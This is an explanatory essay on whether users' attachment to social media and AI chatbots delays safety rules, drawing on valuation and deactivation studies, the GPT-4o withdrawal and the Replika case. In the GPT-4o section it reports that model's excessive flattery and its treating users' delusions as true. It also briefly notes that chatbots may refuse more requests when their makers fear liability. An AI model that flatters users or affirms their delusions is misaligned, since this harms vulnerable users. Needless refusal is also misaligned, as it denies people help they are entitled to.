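# Why popular AI products are hard to regulate, and what the social media record shows

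## The claim that popularity blocks safety rules

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok grew for almost two decades in the United States with few national safety rules. One explanation is that too many people depended on them. Users did not want to lose the platforms, and politicians did not want to be blamed for spoiling them. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT passed a billion users in about four years, and people who accept this explanation often predict that safety rules for AI will come late for the same reason.

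*Demand-side inertia* is delay in regulating a product that comes from users' attachment to it, or from politicians' expectation of that attachment. Attachment here means whatever makes a user unwilling to lose the product, whether usefulness, habit, social need or an emotional bond.

The law professor Gaia Bernstein argues in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* that outsiders can influence a new technology's design and the way it makes money only for a short period. By the time the harms of social media were plain, it was already part of childhood, and companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had large interests to defend. Bernstein thinks that AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, are still in the early period, and wants legislators to act before it ends. David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social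 Control of Technology* (1980): a technology is easy to change early on, but by the time a society knows its effects, changing it has become difficult. Bernstein accepts that a rule made early may block benefits nobody has seen yet.

### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the claim has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Many people depend on the product.
2. Their dependence makes them resist rules on it, or makes politicians expect them to.
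3. Such resistance was a main cause of the slow response to social media.
4. AI products resemble social media in the respects that matter.
5. People who avoid a product on their own do not change its maker's conduct enough to replace rules.

Therefore safety rules for AI will come late, unless something breaks the link between popularity and inaction.

Legislators might avoid a rule because they wrongly expect users to resist it. The historical premise is a strong claim, since it requires users' resistance to have been a *main* cause of delay, and most political delays have several causes. Someone could accept that history and still reject the forecast because a chatbot is too unlike a social network for one to predict the other. The premise about individual avoidance has no bearing on when rules arrive, but it belongs in the argument because late rules would matter much less if customers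 could discipline companies simply by leaving.

### How many people use these products

Social media's wide use is easy to document. DataReportal's *Global social media statistics* (2026) gives 5.81 billion social media "user identities" at the start of October 2026, equal to nearly seven in ten people on Earth. Identities don't correspond exactly to people, since some users hold several accounts. Meta (2026) instead counts people, and reports that 3.60 billion used at least one of its apps on an average day in June 2026. The typical social media user spends 19 hours and 18 minutes a week on social media and visits between six and seven platforms a month.

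The largest chatbots have reached a similar scale. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026), citing results from Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports that the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users by late October, up from 650 million a year earlier. Meta's assistant, which the company builds into apps that people already have, had also passed a billion monthly users when Meta (2025) discussed that year's third-quarter results. Adding these figures together would be a mistake because some people use all three assistants, which economists call multi-homing, and because a weekly count measures something different from a monthly one.

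Global totals also make chatbots look more widely used than they are. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. In that survey, 24% used a chatbot every day, 25% less often, and 51% not at all (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). About seven in ten of the non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year. So although nearly everyone in the US is familiar with chatbots, about half of adults had no use of their own to protect from safety rules.

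People can also use a product without depending on it. Bernstein cites a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly, yet judges that teenagers are less invested in companions than in social media or games. The number of users sets an upper limit on how many might resist a rule, but gives little idea of how much they would mind it.

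### Users' reluctance and companies' resistance

The main rival explanation for slow regulation is *supply-side resistance*, or delay caused by companies' lobbying, campaign spending, lawsuits and economic weight. *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, a 2024 essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, argues that the largest technology firms use their wealth to block any serious law that would limit their power, and that members of Congress accept their contributions. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) likewise attribute slow regulation mainly to institutions, citing the legal protections that shielded platforms from liability, Congress's failure to pass a general privacy law, and heavy industry lobbying against AI bills in California. They give ordinary users a small role, mainly that of helping a little by trying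 non-commercial products.

Many statements of the popularity claim combine the two explanations. Bernstein writes that minimum ages for social media met strong opposition because the platforms were central to many adolescents' lives and large companies depended on them for income. These are separate causes. Adolescents do not vote, so if their attachment slowed a law, it must have done so through other people, such as parents who dreaded arguing with their children about it.

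User opposition and company lobbying are hard to tell apart from outside, because an observer sees only that a bill died in committee or that there was no bill at all. Popularity can strengthen both, because a widely used product has more users who might object to a rule and its maker has more money for lobbyists. Meta, for example, took in $60.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 from apps with 3.6 billion daily users. A finding that popular products escape regulation would therefore fit either explanation. Public arguments do not help much, because a company that opposes a rule has every reason to talk about its users and not its profits, and a legislator who drops a bill to please a donor can also cite the users. Companies can also recruit their users as allies, which gives them what political scientists call platform power.

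One way to test whether users' attachment or company opposition holds up regulation is to look at a rule that would be very expensive for companies but that users would never notice. Such a rule should pass without much trouble if attachment is the obstacle, and stall like the others if companies are. Comparing countries can help too. Sanders and Schneier point out that Europe adopted a comprehensive privacy law nearly ten years ago and the United States still has none, although Europeans and Americans use many of the same apps. Attachment alone cannot explain that difference. But the comparison does not rule out attachment as a partial cause, because a privacy law takes away very little that users value, and attachment might matter more for rules that take away more.

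The best strategy for a supporter of safety rules depends on whether the obstacle is users or a well-funded lobby. If it is users, it makes sense to write rules that leave the product mostly intact, or to win users over, but either approach does little about a lobby.

### Why a large public can lose to one company

A safety rule can fail even when nobody is attached to the product it would restrict. The reason is the *collective action problem*, which the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone in a group gets a benefit whether or not they helped to obtain it, each member has a reason to leave the work to others. In a large group, hardly anyone may do the work, although all of them would gain.

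Suppose 50 million people use one company's product. A safety rule would be worth $4 a year to each user, or $200 million in total, and would cost the company $100 million a year. The rule is worth having because its benefits are twice its costs. But no user will give up an evening for $4, especially when one more letter to a legislator barely changes the odds. The company, however, can gain from lobbying without anyone else contributing. If spending $5 million lowers the rule's chances by ten percentage points, it saves the company an average of $10 million in the first year alone.

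Every user in this example wants the rule, but it may well still fail. So if a popular product went without rules for years, that by itself is no evidence that its users blocked them.

If the rule also makes every user prove their identity, a nuisance each would pay $6 a year to avoid, users are $2 a year worse off with the rule and would rather not have it. But 50 million people who each stand to lose $2 are as badly placed to organise against a rule as they were to organise for one. Their reluctance could reach the legislature through an election, if legislators believe that voters will remember the nuisance when they choose whom to support, or through the company, which can put a message on every user's screen.

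The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many. When a few people benefit and many bear the costs, the few organise and the many hardly notice. Leaving a harmful product unregulated often fits that pattern, because the maker keeps the revenue while the harm is spread across the public. A safety rule does the reverse, spreading benefits thinly across the public and imposing costs on a handful of firms. Wilson thought such rules pass mainly when somebody, perhaps a campaigner or an ambitious legislator, rouses the public, often after a scandal.

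Users' attachment to a product makes it harder for campaigners to rouse the public, because a rule that users notice places some of its burden on that same public. But some harm falls heavily on a few people. A family whose child has been badly hurt has as strong a motive as any company, though far less money.

### Leaving and complaining

Rules are only one way to change a company's behaviour. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a product or organisation that has gone bad: *exit*, which is leaving it, and *voice*, which is complaining in order to change it. Asking a legislature for a safety law is a political form of voice.

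Attachment makes a product hard to leave, though the reasons differ between products. On a social network, the difficulty comes largely from other people. *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* describes how hard it is to leave Facebook while all one's friends are still there, and notes that a whole circle of friends can almost never arrange to move together. This is a network effect, meaning that the product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. A chatbot works just as well for a person whose friends have never used it. The essay suggests that chatbot users might instead stay because the assistant has accumulated knowledge of their lives, or because it feels like a friend or therapist.

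Early signs suggest that users can leave any one chatbot fairly easily. Rijo reports estimates by the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of American prompts, across seven assistants, fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore gave no sample sizes or margins of error, and a share can fall because new users go elsewhere rather than because old ones leave. Still, such a fast shift would be surprising if chatbots held their users the way social networks do. This is some evidence against the premise that the two kinds of product are alike. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that popularity blocks safety rules, because a safety rule normally covers every assistant on the market, and people who would happily switch from ChatGPT to Gemini might still be furious at losing both.

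Hirschman's distinction between leaving and complaining also raises a problem for the claim. Customers who cannot leave have, if anything, more reason to complain, because they have no other option. The claim therefore holds only if attachment to a product also makes users complain less. That can happen if they fear that a safety law will take away something they want to keep, though whether the fear is reasonable depends on the law.

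### Which rules users would notice

The rules under discussion for social media and AI differ greatly in what they would change for an ordinary user.

| Kind of rule | What it requires | What users would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company publishes risks, audits or data sources, or tells users that a chatbot is not human | Usually nothing; at most a recurring notice |
| Age limit | The company keeps out users below a set age | Minors lose access, and adults may have to prove their age |
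| Duty of care | The company takes reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm | Nothing directly, but some features may change |
| Liability | Injured people can sue the company for damages | Nothing directly; perhaps more caution or higher prices |
| Testing before release | The company or an outside examiner checks a new system before the public gets it | A later launch |
| Ban | The company withdraws a product or a feature | The loss itself |

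If users' attachment to a product obstructs safety rules, as the claim supposes, it should obstruct bans and age limits much more than the other rules. But companies have reason to care about all six. Users' attachment is therefore a poor first guess at why a liability bill or a testing requirement stalls.

Testing before release should disrupt users especially little, because people seldom miss what they have never had. When Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model in October 2026, it at first gave access only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders, as Rijo reports. The billion people with the Gemini app kept the app they had. Earlier that month, Google had removed two of the three models available to free accounts, a change users could hardly overlook. A law that took away models in this way would affect people's daily habits at once. Rules on future systems should therefore meet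 less resistance from users than rules on systems already in use, which supports Bernstein's case for moving early.

The table does not show some differences between users. Bernstein lists several measures for AI companions, including limits on manipulative praise and declarations of affection, and mentions a North Carolina bill that would stop chatbots from creating emotional dependence. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets would never notice such a rule, but it could spoil the product for someone who treats the chatbot as a friend. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support, so this second group is a minority, but it may be a passionate one.

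Duties of care and liability can also affect users indirectly. A company that fears lawsuits may make its chatbot refuse more requests or drop a feature that people enjoy, and it can tell users that the law is to blame. The people who lose most from age limits are too young to vote. Adult voters face at worst an identity check, and some of them are parents who would welcome the rule.

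## How strongly people are attached to social media and AI products

Users will resist a rule only if they mind losing what it takes away, and how much they mind depends partly on why they use the product. Someone who opens Instagram forty times a day out of habit might welcome a law that made it less absorbing, but a person who runs a small business with a chatbot's help would probably not want to lose it.

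Usefulness is the simplest source of attachment. People use chatbots to draft letters and social networks to get news, and they would need a substitute if they lost either. Researchers measure usefulness by asking people what they do with a product and how much they would need to be paid to go without it.

Habit and weak self-control make people use a product more than they meant to. Researchers test for these by paying people to cut back for a few weeks and checking whether use stays low after the payments stop, or by offering people a tool to limit their own use and counting how many adopt it.

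Social need arises because other people use the product. Researchers can test for it by checking whether people would accept less money to quit if their friends quit too.

An emotional bond is attachment to the product itself as a kind of companion. Researchers look for it in interviews, in what users write after losing the product, and in questionnaires such as LLM-D12, which measures reliance on a chatbot for getting things done separately from reliance on it for company. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study in South Korea, used that questionnaire to find dependent users. Ten of them spent four days trying to work without chatbots.

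### Putting a price on going without

A person's *willingness to accept* is the smallest payment they would accept to give up a product for a stated time. It measures total attachment, because the payment must cover lost usefulness, the effort of breaking a habit, missing friends and anything else the person would mind.

Simply asking for the figure invites exaggeration, since naming a high price costs nothing. Economists get round this with a procedure named after Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak:

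1. The participant names the smallest sum for which they would stay off the product for, say, four weeks.
2. A computer produces an offer that the participant's answer cannot influence.
3. If the offer is at least as high as the sum the participant named, the participant receives the offer and must stay off. If it is lower, there is no deal.
4. The researchers check that the participant really stayed off before paying.

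Under these rules, people do best by stating their true minimum. Suppose someone's true minimum is $80. If they claim $120 and the computer offers $100, they miss a deal that would have left them $20 better off. If they claim $50 and the computer offers $60, they have to go without the product for $20 less than it is worth to them.

Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow used this procedure in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They recruited 2,743 American Facebook users through Facebook ads in the autumn of 2018 and found that the median user asked for $100 to give it up for four weeks. They then ran an experiment on the 61% who had asked for less than $102. They paid a randomly chosen group $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before that year's midterm elections, while the others used Facebook as usual.

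Quitting Facebook freed about an hour a day. People who quit spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone, and they knew less about the news. Their wellbeing, measured by an index of survey answers, rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using the Facebook app about a fifth less than people who had not quit.

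In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) reports that people who had just spent a month without Facebook, and felt slightly better, still wanted a median of about $86 to stay off it for another month. He suggests several reasons. Participants may have stayed close to the price they had named before, or the improvement may have been too small for them to notice. They may also have wanted things that questions about mood do not measure, such as political news and contact with relatives.

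The experiment left out the 39% of participants who had asked for $102 or more to give up Facebook for a month. They are the people most likely to object if a law took Facebook away, and nobody knows whether the month without it would have benefited them.

### Use that people would rather cut

Some of that $100 may be compensation for the difficulty of breaking a habit. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to separate habit and weak self-control from other reasons people use social media. In 2020 they had about 2,000 American adults install an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

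One randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using these apps 12 minutes a day less than people who had not been offered payment. The lasting drop suggests that part of their earlier use was habit, because the payments alone would not explain a reduction that continued after they ended.

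Another group got a feature that let them set daily limits on each app, with the limits taking effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. People willing to pay for limits on their future use evidently expect to want more than they think is good for them.

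The economists put both results into a mathematical model of how people weigh the present against the future. They estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that the figure was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

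The brief also lists reasons for caution. The researchers walked participants through the choice of limits, so a feature buried in a phone's settings would have had less effect. They studied only adults, and ran the study before short videos took over most feeds. Both treatments improved people's concentration, but neither had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

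A product that people overuse can still be valuable to them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while a single platform gives them benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion.

These results suggest that dependence may not always make people resist rules. In the same study, about 40% of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, and 42% wanted no change. A law requiring phones to come with optional time limits would give the first group something they had been willing to pay for, and the others could switch the limits off. When attachment comes from weak self-control, some of the heaviest users may support such a rule.

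### Larger experiments on quitting

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the biggest deactivation study so far. Meta and outside academics ran it together before the 2020 presidential election, though Meta did not pay the academics and could not block their results. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who would accept $25 a week to stay off the platform. About a quarter stayed off for six weeks and the rest for one.

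Six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Both effects are small next to the 0.27 the researchers cite for the average psychological intervention. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it on them. So one app is easy to replace with another, and a person who can do without Instagram may still be strongly attached to having something to scroll through.

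Felton (2026) points out that these experiments usually test what happens when one person quits and their friends stay. That person loses touch with a group that still meets online, which is different from living in a town where nobody uses the app. The price people name for quitting alone therefore includes compensation for being left out, which they might not need if a rule applied to everyone.

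Most participants have also been American or Western European. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) expect the effects to differ from place to place, so they have run pilot experiments in three countries and plan a worldwide one (*Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*).

### What chatbots are worth to their users

For AI chatbots, the best estimates come from hypothetical offers. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. Each person answered yes or no to a single offer. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

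P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln p))

Here *p* is the amount offered, and *a* and *b* are fitted to the data. The median willingness to accept is the amount at which the curve reaches one half, or e^(−a/b). To get the mean, the researchers add up the share of people who would refuse at every amount from zero to $500.

In March 2026, the median value users placed on chatbots was $11.40 and the mean was $124.50. The mean was much higher because a minority of users valued chatbots very highly. About 12% refused even $500, and counted at $500 each, they account for about $60 of the mean.

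Half of users, then, said they would give up every chatbot for a month for $11.40 or less. In Pew's survey a month earlier, 51% of American adults did not use chatbots, so only about a quarter of all adults would have wanted more than $11.40, and around 6% would have refused $500. These figures are rough because the two surveys defined users differently, but they suggest that most adults would lose little by going without chatbots, while a few would lose a great deal.

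The figures for Facebook are much higher.

| Product given up | Kind of offer | Median price |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook for four weeks, 2018 | Real money | $100 |
| Facebook for a month, current users (Sunstein) | Hypothetical | $99 |
| All AI chatbots for a month, July 2025 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Hypothetical | $3.40 |
| All AI chatbots for a month, March 2026 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Hypothetical | $11.40 |

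Some of the gap between $11 and $99 may come from the methods. People who have to come up with a price themselves tend to pick round numbers such as $100, and the chatbot surveys included people who rarely used the tools. But the distortion would have to be very large to explain the whole gap, so the typical chatbot user in early 2026 was probably less attached than the typical Facebook user.

That may not last. A smaller survey in December 2024 put the median for chatbots at 52 cents, and it rose about twentyfold over the next 15 months. But according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, and the total value to American users rose to $183 billion a year only because there were more users.

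How often people use chatbots best predicts the price they ask. The median was $36.90 higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, and people who used chatbots for work also asked for more. Prices did not differ clearly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which fits the earlier evidence that people switch easily. Many users already divide their work between assistants. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of American users, and that Claude handled a third of coding tasks even though far fewer people used it as their main assistant.

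People may understate their emotional bonds with chatbots in surveys because they are embarrassed by them. *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) asked 1,989 people about possible uses of a chatbot. Practical uses attracted the most interest and romance the least, but participants thought other people were more interested than they were, and the gap was widest for the least socially acceptable uses. Making the chatbot free raised interest sharply for practical purposes and much less for relationships, as one would expect if embarrassment, as well as price, deters people from using a chatbot for romance.

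Researchers have also begun paying people to stop using chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 2,895 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day agreed to abstain from AI assistants, some for 14 days and others for one day. A browser extension blocked the sites. The longer break made people less lonely and more sociable. But the experiment included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, so the results exclude anyone who would have refused that amount, just as the 2018 Facebook results excluded the keenest users.

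### Whether choices or answers show what people want

The value people put on a product can also vary enormously with the wording of the question. In a pilot survey, Sunstein asked some Facebook users how much they would pay to use it for a month, and others how much they would have to be paid to stop using it for a month. The median answers were $1 and $59. In a larger survey, they were $5 and $99. People usually ask about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, which is known as the *endowment effect*, but in the larger survey the ratio was about twenty to one.

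Sunstein suggests that some users would not pay for Facebook because they consider time on it wasted, even though they keep using it. Others may have said they would pay nothing in protest at the idea of being charged for something that had always been free.

Research on privacy has a similar problem. People tell pollsters that they care deeply about their personal data but then hand it over for trivial rewards, a mismatch known as the *privacy paradox*. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker found that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology became much more willing to reveal their friends' email addresses when offered a free pizza.

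Many economists would trust people's choices over what they tell pollsters, because choices have consequences for the people who make them. On that view, legislators can discount much of what voters say about wanting privacy or safer social media as long as those voters keep using the products.

The law professor Daniel Solove disagrees. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), he argues that the poll is about privacy in general, while a person who accepts an app's terms is making one decision about one exchange, often with little idea of where the data will go. Such a person can want a privacy law without contradiction, because a law would protect them everywhere at once, which refusing one app would not do.

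People's choices also depend on which option they start with. For *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers gift cards. Some received an anonymous $10 card and could swap it for a $12 card that would link their purchases to their names. About half kept the anonymous card. Others started with the $12 card and could swap it for the anonymous one, and only about one in ten did. Both groups chose between the same two cards, so neither result can be taken as the true value people place on privacy.

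Problems with self-control are another reason not to assume that every choice reflects what a person wants on reflection. Participants in *Digital Addiction* chose to open Instagram in the evening, but the day before they had chosen to be locked out of it. Anyone who infers what people want from their behaviour has to explain which of these choices to go by.

Users already have Facebook and ChatGPT, so a rule that took either away would be a loss. The amount of money people would accept to give up a product is therefore the better guide to how angry they would be. The deactivation experiments are more useful for judging whether the rule would leave them better off. In both cases the experiments are about losing a whole product. Most safety rules would take away far less, so these prices exaggerate what users have at stake.

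### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI took away GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users were attached to. It was released in May 2024 and had been the default in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, by the independent researcher Wu (2026). Many users liked the model's warm manner, but it could go too far. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o flatter people excessively.

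On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o for most users. Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some people had built a way of working around the old model that no longer functioned, while others felt bereaved. One user, in a post that drew 10,000 upvotes, said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

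OpenAI backed down within days. On 10 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return, and it came back as an option for paying subscribers. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake and wrote that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies.

GPT-4o remained available for six more months. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had kept the model because subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its style, and that newer models now offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Supporters protested again,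 but this time OpenAI retired the model as planned.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 800,000 people. The number choosing GPT-4o on a given day was probably lower, since fewer people use ChatGPT every day than every week, but it may well have been in the hundreds of thousands. Most users could not choose GPT-4o because they did not subscribe. Its share among people who could choose it must have been higher than 0.1%, though OpenAI did not publish that share.

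### Who wanted GPT-4o back

The campaign gathered on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers sorted them by theme. In about 13% of the posts, the writer relied on the model for work or other tasks, which Lai calls instrumental dependency. In about 27%, the writer treated the model as a friend or companion (relational attachment), and 6% showed both.

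These percentages are shares of posts, not people, and the posts came from just 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, so a few prolific writers could have shaped the results. People who join a campaign to save a model are also bound to be more attached to it than other users, and may exaggerate their grief for an audience. Lai acknowledges most of these limits. The study shows well what the most committed users said, but not how common those users were.

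Lai also found that the way OpenAI removed the model affected how users protested. Users made claims about their rights in 52% of posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such strong language, so the 52% figure is imprecise, but the pattern suggests that some of the anger was about having no say. Legislators could avoid some of that anger by phasing a rule in or by leaving adults a choice.

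Few posts mentioned moving to a competitor. Lai explains this with Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. A person who believes their companion exists only inside one company's model cannot take it elsewhere, so the only option left is to complain. Such a user may find it as hard to leave as someone whose friends are all on Facebook.

Wu's study, published in August 2026, covers a longer period. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in several languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a small AI model to classify them. By then the discussion had moved well beyond getting the model back. Users argued about how its behaviour had changed while it was still available, whether its replacements were adequate, and what a company owes people before it retires a model. So the campaign continued after the first few days of shock, although the number of posts doesn't show how many people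 wrote them.

GPT-4o, the model these users defended, was less safe than its replacement, GPT-5, in at least one respect. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had another AI system play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and graded the replies over 20-turn conversations. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. This behaviour included flattering the user and treating delusions as true. GPT-5 was still far from faultless and rarely challenged the user.

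Bernstein lists limits on manipulative praise among the measures for AI companions, but flattery may be part of what people loved about GPT-4o.

Between August and February, OpenAI built some of the old model's warmth into the new ones, and many users stopped using the old one. The company also gave about two weeks' notice this time. The protesters may have felt as strongly as before, but OpenAI had less to lose by ignoring them.

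No law or regulator was involved in either month, so the case is limited evidence about safety rules. A subscriber can cancel the same evening, and the company could restore an old model as an option without taking anything from anyone else. To stop a safety law, the same people would have to persuade legislators who also hear from parents, doctors, and families suing over harm from chatbots.

An earlier case did involve a regulator. Replika is an app that provides an AI companion, and some users had romantic or sexual conversations with theirs. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Within days, Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Research that Lai reviews describes users who felt as if their companion had died and felt betrayed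 by the company.

In March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February but didn't offer it to new users, who had little reason to protest because they had never had it. As with GPT-4o, the company placated the customers who were already attached.

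## Products that many of their own users wish did not exist

Someone could demand $50 to quit Instagram while others stay on it and still be glad to see the app disappear, because part of that $50 compensates them for being left out.

A person is in a *collective trap* when they use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist. They can stop using it, but everyone else would still have it. Collective traps are therefore an exception to economists' usual assumption that people who keep using a product are better off for it, since otherwise they would stop.

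*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many TikTok and Instagram users wish the platforms did not exist.

### Three prices for the same app

In the summer of 2023 the economists surveyed students from 365 American universities, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They asked each user to put a price on four weeks without the app in three situations:

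1. The student leaves and everyone else stays.
2. The student leaves, and the researchers have also offered money to every other participating student at the same university to leave.
3. All the participating students leave together, including the one answering. The researchers pay each of the others just enough to make up for the loss.

In the third situation, the price could be negative. If a student wanted everyone to leave even without being paid, the researchers offered them money to keep things as they were. The largest offer the student would refuse is, in effect, what they would pay for everyone to leave.

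| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average price to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average price to leave when others are also paid to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average price for everyone to leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who wanted everyone to leave, even unpaid | 60% | 46% |

Slightly different figures from an early version of the study still circulate. In 2023 the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute reported that users wanted $59 to leave TikTok if everyone else stayed, but would pay $28 for everyone to leave. It also reported that 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the apps existed.

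The TikTok result is much more certain than the Instagram result. Instagram users were about evenly split, and their answers varied so widely that the $6 average has a margin of error of about $14. The median Instagram user wanted to be paid $10 for everyone to leave.

People who did not use the apps disliked them more than users did. Among students who were not on TikTok, 83% would have paid something for others to leave it, and the average amount was $65. Economists call this kind of harm an *externality* because it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it.

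### Whether students believed the offers

Students had a reason to answer truthfully only if they thought the researchers might act on their answers. This was fairly easy to arrange for the question about leaving on their own. Bursztyn and colleagues said they would pick one student at random from each university, make that student a real offer, and then check the student's profile and phone records.

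A mass departure was harder to make believable. The researchers said they would arrange one at any university where they recruited more than two-thirds of the students. One randomly chosen student's decision would then apply to everybody. If that student went back to the app early, the break would end for everyone and the student would get no money. This stopped students from choosing to take their classmates off the app while planning to stay on it themselves.

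No university came near the two-thirds needed for a mass departure, so none took place. The researchers admit that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of a mass departure at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely favored it more. Disbelief that it would happen therefore probably did not produce the result, though nobody has observed how students feel during a real month without Instagram on campus.

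### One student's choice

Suppose Ana, a student, uses Instagram. The table shows how much four weeks in each situation are worth to her, compared with four weeks at a university where nobody uses Instagram. The numbers are invented.

| | Other students stay | Other students leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ana stays | −$15 | +$20 |
| Ana leaves | −$60 | $0 |

Compared with a world without Instagram, Ana is $15 worse off if she and the others stay, and $60 worse off if she alone leaves. So she stays, and would want $45 to leave. A researcher who asked only about leaving alone would conclude that Instagram is worth $45 to her, even though she would pay $15 for everyone to leave.

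The two prices are linked:

price to leave alone = value of the app's existence + cost of being left out

For Ana, that is $45 = −$15 + $60. For the average TikTok user in the experiment, it is $55 = −$24 + $79, where $79 is the cost of being the only one off TikTok.

Ana and her friends could agree to quit together, but once the others had left, she would gain $20 by going back, and so would anyone else with the same preferences. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by staying whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all left. A rule that made everyone leave would make Ana $15 better off. Many real students seem to have similar preferences, since the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to leave when classmates were being paid to leave too. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students might enjoy being among the few who still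 know what is happening on TikTok.

A trap can start with a few people. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a mathematical model by the economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton. In it, "instigators" join a network early because they enjoy the status, which puts pressure on "resistors", who dislike the network but eventually join because staying away becomes worse. The model also suggests that a modest tax may fail once the trap has formed. One person's departure hardly changes the size of the network, so a tax equal to the harm that one user does is too small to make many people leave. Ending the trap may take a ban or a tax high enough to collapse the network.

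### What a legislator could get wrong

About nine in ten TikTok users in the experiment wanted to be paid to leave the platform on their own, but six in ten would have chosen for everyone to leave without payment. A legislator who knew only the first figure would expect users to strongly oppose any restriction. Measuring each person's attachment separately can therefore hide demand for a rule that applies to everyone, which weakens the premise that people who depend on a product will resist rules on it.

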